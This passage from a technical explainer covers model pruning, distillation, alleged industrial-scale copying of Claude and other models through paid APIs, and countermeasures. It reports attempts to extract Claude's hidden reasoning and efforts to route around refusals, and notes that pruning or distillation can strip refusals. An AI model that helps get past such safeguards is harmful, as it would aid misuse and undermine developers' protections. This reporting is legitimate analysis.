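The error column shows the more serious objection to pruning. Deleting the two smallest of every four values causes an error of about 36%, and storing the remaining values more precisely doesn't reduce it, whereas rounding error roughly halves with every added bit. Pruning also did worse in real models. Qin measured GSM8K scores with pruned 4-bit weights and with unpruned 3-bit weights of the same size, and the pruned weights scored 9.6 points lower on a Llama model and 18.4 points lower on a Qwen model.

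Two-in-four pruning makes more sense when the chip is already using its fastest number format. NVIDIA's H100 cannot multiply in 4 bits, so FP8 is its practical limit. Qin compared Sparse-Llama, a two-in-four version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers had retrained on 13 billion tokens, with the unpruned model, serving both in FP8. The pruned model processed prompts 27% faster and generated answers 16–18% faster, with no significant difference on GSM8K. Qin also retrained a pruned model on one billion tokens. It reached nearly the same perplexity as Sparse-Llama but solved only half as many GSM8K problems, so perplexity is a poor guide to when retraining is finished.

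On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, 4-bit pruning has to keep two of every four adjacent pairs of weights. Each index can then cover two weights, so the pruned weights take up about 63% of their original 4-bit size instead of 75%, but pruning in pairs discards more useful weights. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) starts with a combination of SparseGPT and GPTQ, then trains the pattern and the remaining weights together with rounding applied. On Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, this training raised the average score from 89.7% to 96.1% of the original model's, compared with 99.4% for NVFP4 without pruning. The pruned format served up to 18% more tokens than the fastest unpruned 4-bit software, which is a modest gain given the larger drop in score.

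Software support is also shrinking. vLLM, the serving program, dropped two-in-four pruning in 2026 because few people used it.

### Removing channels and retraining

NVIDIA's Minitron work is the best-known research on structured pruning. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) pruned a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, then retrained the smaller models by distillation, with the original model as the teacher. This took up to 40× fewer training tokens per model than training from scratch.

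In a 2026 successor, *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues applied the approach to a mixture-of-experts model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super. They reduced it from 120.7 to 75.3 billion parameters, or from 241 to 151 GB at 16 bits. They kept all the experts but removed channels inside them, and let each token use fewer experts. A search program measured how sensitive each layer was and pruned some layers much harder than others.

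They pruned in three rounds and retrained after each, because removing part of one layer changes which parts of the others matter. The rounds used 24, 43.2 and 52.8 billion tokens. Pruning in three rounds instead of one raised the average score by only 0.57 points. Further distillation on longer texts was allowed up to 100 billion tokens at each of two text lengths. A stage of reinforcement learning added little.

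| Test | Original, 16-bit | Original, NVFP4 | Pruned, 16-bit | Pruned, NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 83.8 | 83.5 | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 80.5 | 79.7 | 78.6 | 78.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 92.2 | 89.9 | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| SWE-Bench (fixing software bugs) | 59.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 72.8 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 69.0 |
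| MMLU-ProX (several languages) | 79.5 | 79.0 | 77.5 | 76.5 |

Pruning reduced accuracy more than NVFP4 did on every test in the table, although it made the model only 1.6× smaller and NVFP4 typically shrinks one by more than 3×. But pruning also gave NVIDIA a speedup that quantisation had not. With both models in NVFP4, the pruned one served about twice as many tokens per second as the unpruned one on the same eight chips. Structured pruning needs no index, so the size savings from pruning and quantisation multiply here as well.

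Removing whole layers is riskier. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested a Minitron model that had been trained on about 94 billion tokens after losing half its layers. The pruned model kept only 49% of the original's GSM8K score, though better data and further fine-tuning might recover more, according to the paper.

### Removing experts without retraining

Expert pruning suits mixture-of-experts models because nearly all their weights are in the experts, and some experts contribute little. The difficulty is telling which. REAP, the method that Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, developed at the chip company Cerebras, runs sample text through the model and scores each expert like this:

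score = average of (router's weight for the expert × size of the expert's output)

The average covers only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. Suppose expert A handles 10,000 tokens with a router weight of 0.1 and an output of size 2, while expert B handles 50 tokens with a weight of 0.5 and an output of size 3. A rule based on frequency would remove B. REAP gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 1.5, so it removes A and keeps B.

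Lasby and colleagues tested REAP on two large models without retraining them. The model only had to process the sample text, which was at most 200 million tokens long.

| Model | Experts removed | Coding | SWE-Bench Verified | Tool use | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | None | 63.6 | 54.0 | 69.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 62.4 | 54.0 | 69.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | 61.9 | 52.2 | 67.4 | 69.2 |
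| Kimi-K2 | None | 63.1 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 78.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 25% | 64.0 | 58.0 | 63.5 | 77.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 50% | 62.4 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 64.3 |

Removing half the experts takes the Qwen model from about 480 GB in FP8 to not much more than 240 GB. When the researchers removed the least-used half instead, its coding score fell to 1. Kimi-K2 was already in a 4-bit format when it was pruned, so expert pruning can follow quantisation. The paper fairly calls the coding results "near-lossless", but Kimi-K2 lost almost 14 points on multiple-choice questions, and its score on multi-turn tool use fell from 35.5 to 16.4.

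REAP scores each expert separately, although experts often work in pairs. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also measures each pair's joint contribution and avoids removing both members of an important pair. With half the experts removed, this method beat REAP by an average of 2.8 points on a test of software agents.

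### How the damage shows

Pruned models tend to lose facts before skills. For *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral pruned a 24-billion-parameter model in stages to 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters and retrained the smaller models on one to three trillion tokens. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 79.3 to 74.9, 68.1 and 59.2. The smallest model still scored higher than the original at maths, 60.1 to 55.8, probably because it learned from a version of the original with extra training in following instructions. Retraining can restore a skill through new examples, but rare facts may hardly appear in the retraining data.

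Expert pruning also damages abilities that the sample text doesn't cover. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text to choose which experts to prune, some of the pruned models scored zero on code. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found a similar effect on languages when they used REAP with English text to remove a quarter of the experts from four models. Reading comprehension fell by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.3% in English and from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, which is no better than guessing.

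The likely reason is that Lithuanian relies on fewer experts. In the last layers, the eight most-used experts accounted for 55–72% of expert selections for Lithuanian, compared with 19–39% for English, and pruning based on English sample text removed some of them. The damaged models invented words, switched to English or failed to stop generating text. Using sample text in Lithuanian, or half in each language, prevented most of the loss, and in nearly every case it did not significantly harm English comprehension. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) found, however, that English sample text worked well for seven languages at moderate pruning levels and failed only at aggressive ones. Lithuanian is scarce on the web, which may explain the difference.

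Multiple-choice tests can miss much of the damage from pruning. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, then looked at questions that the original had answered correctly both with and without a list of options. For 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English, the pruned model could still pick the right option but no longer produced the answer without the list. The first token of the right answer had typically fallen to third or fourth in the model's ranking, and a single worked example in the prompt recovered much of the loss. Some knowledge that seems lost is therefore still in the weights, but users who ask a plain question will not get it.

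Pruning could also weaken a model's refusals. If the sample text used to score experts is made up of code, an expert that matters mainly for declining harmful requests could score low and be removed, so the sample text should include such requests.

### When pruning beats a 4-bit format

In most cases, engineers should quantise to 4 bits before they try pruning. In *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Benazir, Chen and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-30B 19% smaller by pruning experts, which raised perplexity by 28.5%. Quantising the weights to about 4 bits made the model 69.5% smaller and raised perplexity by only 0.7%. Perplexity exaggerates the harm from pruning, because the pruned model kept 97% of its average score on seven tasks. Still, quantising the pruned model to 4 bits lowered the score by less than one further point.

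Pruning is worth considering when the 4-bit model is still too large. A trillion-parameter model takes up 0.56 TB in NVFP4. If 95% of its weights are in experts, removing half the experts shrinks it to about 0.30 TB. Quantisation alone would need to go down to 2.4 bits per weight to reach that size. Removing half the experts is worthwhile for a model with one job, such as a coding assistant, when the sample text covers every language and task its users will need. Removing a quarter is much safer than removing half. For a general assistant that has to know obscure facts in many languages, a smaller 4-bit model is probably better.

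Structured pruning with retraining is worth considering when speed matters as much as memory and the operator serves enough traffic to recover the cost of training on 100 billion tokens or more. Two-in-four pruning is useful in the narrowest set of cases, where the chip lacks 4-bit arithmetic, the workload has long prompts or many simultaneous users, and a retrained version of the model already exists.

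## Distillation: training a smaller model from a larger one's outputs

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. Developers use it to repair heavily pruned models, but the student can also be a separate network with a different design. Training the student requires the teacher's outputs but not its weights. An owner can use distillation to make versions of a model that are cheaper to run, and a competitor with a paid account can use it to copy some of the model's abilities without breaking into a server.

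### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Ordinary training text contains only the token the writer used at each point. The larger model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, known as soft targets, also contain information about the alternatives.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, flattened these probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T:

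probability of a token = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ sum over all tokens of exp(score ÷ T)

Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Token | Teacher's score | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student's score | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 3 | 50.6% |
| sofa | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 2 | 30.7% |
| roof | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 1 | 18.6% |

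At a temperature of 1 the teacher puts nearly everything on "mat", so the other two tokens hardly affect training. At 2 they count for more. The training program compares the two models at the same temperature, using the KL divergence that engineers also use to test quantised models:

loss = λ × T² × KL(teacher, student) + (1 − λ) × ordinary loss on the real text

In the example, the divergence is 0.060, or 0.24 after multiplying by T². Raising the temperature shrinks the corrections to the student's weights by a factor of roughly T², and multiplying by T² cancels this out. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much training emphasizes imitating the teacher relative to predicting the real text.

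Soft targets give the student the most information per token, but they are also the hardest to use. The student and teacher normally need the same vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, like Kimi K3's, storing the teacher's probability for every possible next token at two bytes each would take 320 KB per token of text, or 32,000 TB for 100 billion tokens. Developers therefore either run the teacher during training or store only the most likely tokens at each position. Storing 64 of them at about 4 bytes each would cut the total to about 26 TB.

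### Learning from the teacher's written answers

A simpler method is to have the teacher answer a large set of questions, then discard the bad answers and train the student on the rest as if they were ordinary text. This needs only text from the teacher, so the two models can have different vocabularies and come from different companies. For a reasoning model, the text should include the working as well as the final answer.

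For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME maths contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained the original Qwen model by large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and doesn't use a larger model's outputs, and that version scored 47.0%.

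The drawback is that the student is trained only to continue text that the teacher wrote, so it gets little training in how to recover from its own mistakes halfway through a long answer.

### Learning from graded attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers and the teacher scores them. The teacher calculates a probability for every token the student generated, and training makes the student less likely to repeat tokens to which the teacher assigned a low probability. This requires running the teacher throughout training and having access to its probabilities.

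In a cruder version, the teacher scores the student's whole answer, and that score is the reward in reinforcement learning. A single score gives the student much less information than a score for each token, but this version needs only text from the teacher.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the methods on an 8-billion-parameter student. Alibaba first trained the student on teachers' written answers, then continued training it separately with reinforcement learning and with token-by-token grading. The teachers in this family were Qwen3-32B, which the table shows, and a larger model with 235 billion parameters.

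| Test | Student, written answers only | Then reinforcement learning | Then grading by the teacher | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 81.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 | 72.9 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 | 65.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 68.4 |

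Training the student on the teacher's grades beat reinforcement learning on every test and took about a tenth of the computing time, 1,800 GPU-hours instead of 17,920. Neither figure includes the GPU-hours used to make the teacher. The student came within eight points of a model four times its size. These tests mostly measure skill, though, and students tend to lose more on general knowledge, as Mistral's smaller Ministral 3 models did.

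### When distillation beats training from scratch

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They used soft targets at a temperature of 1. The student's final loss followed a formula of this form:

student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

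N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The factor g depends on how strong the teacher is compared with what the student could achieve by ordinary training.

Adding parameters or text narrows the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's, but the student's loss never falls below the teacher's. Ordinary training doesn't have that limit, so with enough text it catches up with distillation. A better teacher has a lower loss but can widen the gap, because a small student cannot closely imitate a much stronger model, so the strongest available teacher is not always the best one.

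Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is better than training a small model directly under two conditions. The teacher must already exist, or have other uses that justify its cost, and the student's training budget must stay below a threshold that rises with the student's size. A developer who would have to train a teacher for a single student would usually do better to train the small model directly.

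The teacher can account for most of the compute used in distillation. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes about two. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 4.8 × 10²² operations. Running a 70-billion-parameter teacher over the same text takes roughly 1.4 × 10²³, nearly three times as many. If the teacher had to be trained first, on 15 trillion tokens, that would take another 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 130 times as many as training the student.

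The scaling laws describe how well a model predicts ordinary text. The R1 and Qwen3 results support distillation more strongly for reasoning, because training a small model on a few hundred thousand good worked solutions can improve it more than a long period of trial and error.

### Copying through a paid interface

Developers sell access to their models through APIs, which let a customer's software send text to a model and receive text back. APIs do not normally return probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which rules out full soft-target training. A customer can still train a student model on the larger model's written answers, or have the larger model grade the student's work. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude models in both ways.

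The customer gets a set of examples but none of the teacher's parameters, with a narrow exception. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the API for under $20. One layer is far from a working model, but OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces afterwards.

Someone who copies a model this way needs a capable base model, the computing power to train it and engineers who know how. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model and needs only the means to run it. The student also learns little about topics the questions didn't cover, and it may not learn the teacher's refusals. Anthropic warns that distillation could spread dangerous abilities without the usual safeguards. Refusals can also be lost when owners distill their own models, so they should include refusals in the training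 examples.

Anthropic forbids this kind of copying in its terms of service and does not sell access to Claude in China. It is less clear whether such copying also breaks the law. According to a Chinese intellectual property specialist cited in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

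### The September 2026 advisory

In an April 2026 memo to federal agencies, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies say the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, and they call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

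In the advisory, the agencies say that Moonshot used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3 and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. They say that Alibaba copied Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models' programming and customer service, and that MiniMax used Claude and Gemini models for its M2. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

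Some of the dates in the agencies' accusation are inconsistent. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Its updates to both models later that year might explain some of the entries, but nobody could have copied Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. These errors are a reason to give more weight to the developers' own records, which are more specific, but they don't show that the accusation is false.

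### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days after the advisory, gives much higher figures and accuses seven companies. It adds Xiaomi and SenseTime to the agencies' list and leaves out StepFun.

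| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
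| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – | – |

These counts are all minimums. There is also no figure for SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

The exchange totals measure how heavily the companies used Claude, but not every exchange produced a training example. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and several companies also used Claude to write code or to judge other models' answers.

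Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period, most of which went to Opus models. Some contained other companies' internal code and working passwords. Anthropic mentions its Fable model only when discussing Z.AI, which tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up, so its account doesn't confirm the agencies' claim about Fable and Kimi K3.

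The companies have said little in public. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September allegations, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). In June, Alibaba had not responded to the state-run Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on an earlier accusation.

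In July, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and added that distillation is common in both countries. The American research centre CSET translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September the ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless and accused the United States of trying to monopolise the AI industry.

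### 58 gigabytes, compared with terabytes

The earlier accusation against Alibaba gives a figure for comparing the volume of copied text with the size of a model's weights. In a 10 June letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. This period overlaps with that of the 151 million exchanges, so the two figures should not be added.

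Suppose each exchange contains 1,000 tokens and each token takes up 2 bytes:

28.8 million × 1,000 × 2 bytes = 57.6 billion bytes, or about 58 GB

A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per weight and 0.56 TB in NVFP4. The copied text is about 3% of the size of the 16-bit version and 10% of the size of the NVFP4 version.

Anthropic didn't say how long the exchanges were. An average of 1,000 tokens per exchange fits the agencies' mention of billions of tokens and millions of exchanges, but long programming tasks can use far more.

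| Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 28.8 million | 58 GB | 576 GB |
| 151 million | 302 GB | 3.0 TB |

At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the smaller campaign's text would match the size of the 4-bit weights, and the larger campaign's text would exceed the size of the 16-bit weights. Much of that text would be the customer's questions and documents, but the comparison still depends heavily on the assumed length.

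The more important difference is that these answers leave the servers as ordinary sales to customers. Spread over 45 days, 58 GB is 1.3 GB a day, roughly a thousandth of the 1 TB of text that OpenAI is thought to send its users daily. A cap on outgoing data high enough to allow normal business would not stop these answers from leaving.

The text is also cheap. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Fortune, 2026) gives Fable's price as $50 per million output tokens. At that rate, 28.8 billion tokens would cost $1.4 million even if Claude had written all of them, compared with the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. The buyer would still have to pay to train the student.

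### How much of rivals' progress comes from copying

Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it sells such models, and it used the same post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, similarly argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone".

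The experiments with R1 and Qwen3 make this plausible. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to bring a much smaller model close to R1 in maths, and the campaign described in the June letter involved 36 times as many exchanges. Anthropic says that in its own unpublished experiments, distillation considerably improved reasoning, coding and the use of software tools with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

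Sceptics say the accusers have not shown their evidence. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained Kimi K3 in 15 days, because Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July.

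Xian's argument is weaker than it looks. Anthropic had announced Fable 5 on 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, and sold it for three days before the US government forced the company to withdraw it until July. Fifteen days is also enough time to add examples copied from Fable at the end of training, when developers usually use them. But it is far too short to build the rest of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, so most of what went into K3 must have come from elsewhere.

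DeepSeek answered a similar charge in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It wrote that it trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic text on purpose, though some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Many developers have the same problem, because the web now contains so much AI-written text.

Older research suggests that copying has limits. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated these models highly, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and barely improved at tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. Using a better base model helped more than adding copied text. The R1 results show that worked reasoning transfers much better than the short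 answers used in 2023, but those experiments also started with strong base models.

Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines did not need fraudulent accounts to access it. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection, according to Caixin Global.

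Copying probably explains a good deal of how quickly Chinese models have improved at reasoning and at long programming tasks, where the companies concentrated their queries. It explains much less of their general knowledge or their low running costs, which depend on the base model and its design. The volume of copied text is small by the usual standards of training. At 1,000 tokens each, even 151 million exchanges come to about 1% of a 15-trillion-token training run. The agencies' word "core" therefore seems too strong, while Anthropic's "significant part" is believable. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the copied text, which only the accused companies could do.

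Companies allegedly passed requests to Claude, so a good answer from Kimi's website might have come from Claude. Testers who want to know how capable Kimi is should download its weights and run them.

### Finding the accounts

The agencies recommend that developers detect suspicious accounts, alter the answers those accounts receive and share information with other companies. Detection is difficult because each account can look ordinary. Accounts averaged 26 exchanges a day in the Alibaba campaign of April to June and fewer than six for the requests that Moonshot passed on, and many programmers use Claude more than that.

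Developers therefore look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical prompts. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign this way before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic now tries to trace a whole network to one organisation before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time.

This has not stopped the copying. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic's reported totals rose roughly tenfold between February and September, although better detection may account for part of the increase. According to an article in Lawfare, the large resale market for access to American models also serves students, professors and hobbyists. Their demand keeps the resellers in business even when one AI company loses its accounts.

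Detecting fraudulent accounts also affects honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of the fraudulent ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 99,750 honest ones, so about four in five flagged accounts would be honest. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest accounts, that number would fall to about 10,000. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look or an identity check, not an automatic ban. Anthropic can require suspicious users to verify their identity, which is an inconvenience for most people but a serious matter for those with good reasons to stay anonymous.

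### Withholding the reasoning

A developer can also make the answers less useful for training. Withholding the probabilities matters little to most customers, who never look at them, but withholding the model's reasoning is a larger sacrifice. Claude now shows a summary in place of its full reasoning, and companies' efforts to obtain the full text suggest that they value it much more than the summary.

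Hiding a model's reasoning gives incomplete protection against distillation. Anthropic saw a company send more than 12,000 test requests aimed at the hidden reasoning. The safeguards stopped the vast majority, but some succeeded. A model also has to show its answers, and when it works as an agent it has to send its commands to the customer's computer. A student model can learn from these even if the reasoning stays secret.

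Customers lose a way to find out why the model made a mistake, and outside researchers lose a way to study it. Another measure, which Anthropic calls preserved thinking, stops new API accounts from changing the earlier part of a conversation once the model has reasoned about it. This restricts honest developers who edit long conversations to save money or correct errors.

Safeguards against misuse can also make a model harder to copy. Fable's restrictions on cybersecurity requests spoiled Z.AI's attempt to copy its cybersecurity skills, and Z.AI's staff turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. One company's defences may therefore only shift the copying to other models, which is a good reason for companies to share information.

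### Altering the answers

The agencies' most aggressive recommendation is to change the answers, giving suspected copiers text that reads normally but makes poor training data. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Antidistillation Sampling* by adjusting a model's choice of tokens to make its worked solutions less useful to a student model. Students trained on these solutions learned much less maths than students trained on ordinary ones, when the teacher lost a similar amount of accuracy in both cases. But the models were small, and the developer has to predict what will harm a student it has never seen.

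Customers who trigger the detector by mistake would suffer most. A customer whose account is blocked knows it and can appeal, but one who gets subtly worse answers may use them in software or a medical summary without ever finding out. With the error rates in the example above, four honest customers would get worse answers for every copier who did. Developers should therefore alter answers only when they have traced an account to a copying campaign with high confidence. They could also close such an account, so altering its answers makes sense mainly when a ban would move the traffic to accounts they haven't found yet.

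## What compression saves and where it lets models run

Operators pay for AI chips by the hour, so the money compression saves depends on how many more tokens per hour it lets each chip produce. This gain differs greatly between a server with one user and a server with hundreds.

### The lower bound for one user

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so the time the chip needs to read them sets a minimum:

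time per token = bytes of weights read ÷ memory bandwidth

Take a dense model with 70 billion parameters on hardware that reads 3.35 TB per second, the bandwidth of NVIDIA's H100 chip.

| Bits per parameter | Weights | Minimum time per token | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 42 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 70 GB | 21 ms | 48 |
| 4.5 (NVFP4) | 39 GB | 12 ms | 85 |

The arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.14 ms, so with a single user the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for weights to load from memory. Shrinking the weights therefore speeds up the answer almost proportionally.

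The 16-bit model doesn't fit in one H100, which has 80 GB of memory. With two chips, each reads half the weights in 21 ms, but the operator pays for both, so a token still uses 42 ms of chip time.

Adding chips eventually stops making a model faster, because the chips have to exchange intermediate results in every layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, estimates that the delay from these exchanges grows with the square root of the number of chips. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, Erdil's formula gives a minimum time per token of 4.2 ms on 26 H100s at 16 bits, and 2.6 ms on 11 H100s at 4.5 bits. For an operator who wants the fastest possible answers, compression therefore cuts the number of chips by 58% and the time per token by 38%.

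### Many users at once

Servers normally produce tokens for many users in the same step. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's token, so the users share the cost of reading. They do not share the arithmetic, which grows with each user. Erdil's formula for short prompts on a single chip takes whichever is slower:

time per step = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × users ÷ arithmetic speed)

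Dividing by the number of users gives the chip time per token. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The table compares 16-bit weights with weights stored in 4.5 bits each and unpacked to 16 bits for the arithmetic. It ignores the H100's memory limit.

| Users per step | 16-bit weights | 4.5-bit weights | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 ms | 11.8 ms | 3.6× |
| 32 | 1.31 ms | 0.37 ms | 3.6× |
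| 128 | 0.33 ms | 0.14 ms | 2.3× |
| 300 | 0.14 ms | 0.14 ms | None |

With 300 users the chip is busy with arithmetic the whole time, so smaller weights no longer make it faster. Compression then speeds it up only if the chip also does the arithmetic in fewer bits. NVIDIA's newer B200 can perform four times as many operations per second in 4 bits as in 16.

*B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares two 4-bit versions of a trillion-parameter Moonshot model on the same B200 chips. Although the files are about the same size, a million tokens cost $0.40 in INT4 and $0.15 in NVFP4 at 40 tokens per second for each user. The B200 can multiply NVFP4 numbers directly, but not INT4 numbers. Part of the gap, though, comes from running the NVFP4 version on four chips instead of eight, which reduces the traffic between them.

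### Memory for each conversation

The server also has to hold a cache for every conversation, and with long prompts the caches can take up more memory than the weights. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the cache is about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits, so a 10,000-token conversation needs 3.3 GB.

Suppose the operator has two H100s, with 160 GB of memory between them. The 16-bit weights leave 20 GB, enough for six conversations, while the 4.5-bit weights leave about 120 GB, enough for 36. In both cases the chips read nearly 160 GB in each step, which takes 24 ms, so each step produces 6 tokens with the 16-bit weights and 36 with the 4.5-bit weights. The weights are 3.6× smaller but the output is 6× higher, so in this case compression saves more than the compression ratio suggests.

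After that, most of what the chips read is cache, so the next saving has to come from shrinking it. According to NVIDIA figures cited by Huang and colleagues, an NVFP4 cache takes up to 50% less memory than an 8-bit one and lowers accuracy by less than 1%. Some default cache settings in vLLM have failed, which is a reason to test an NVFP4 cache on the model in question.

### Why mixture-of-experts models gain more

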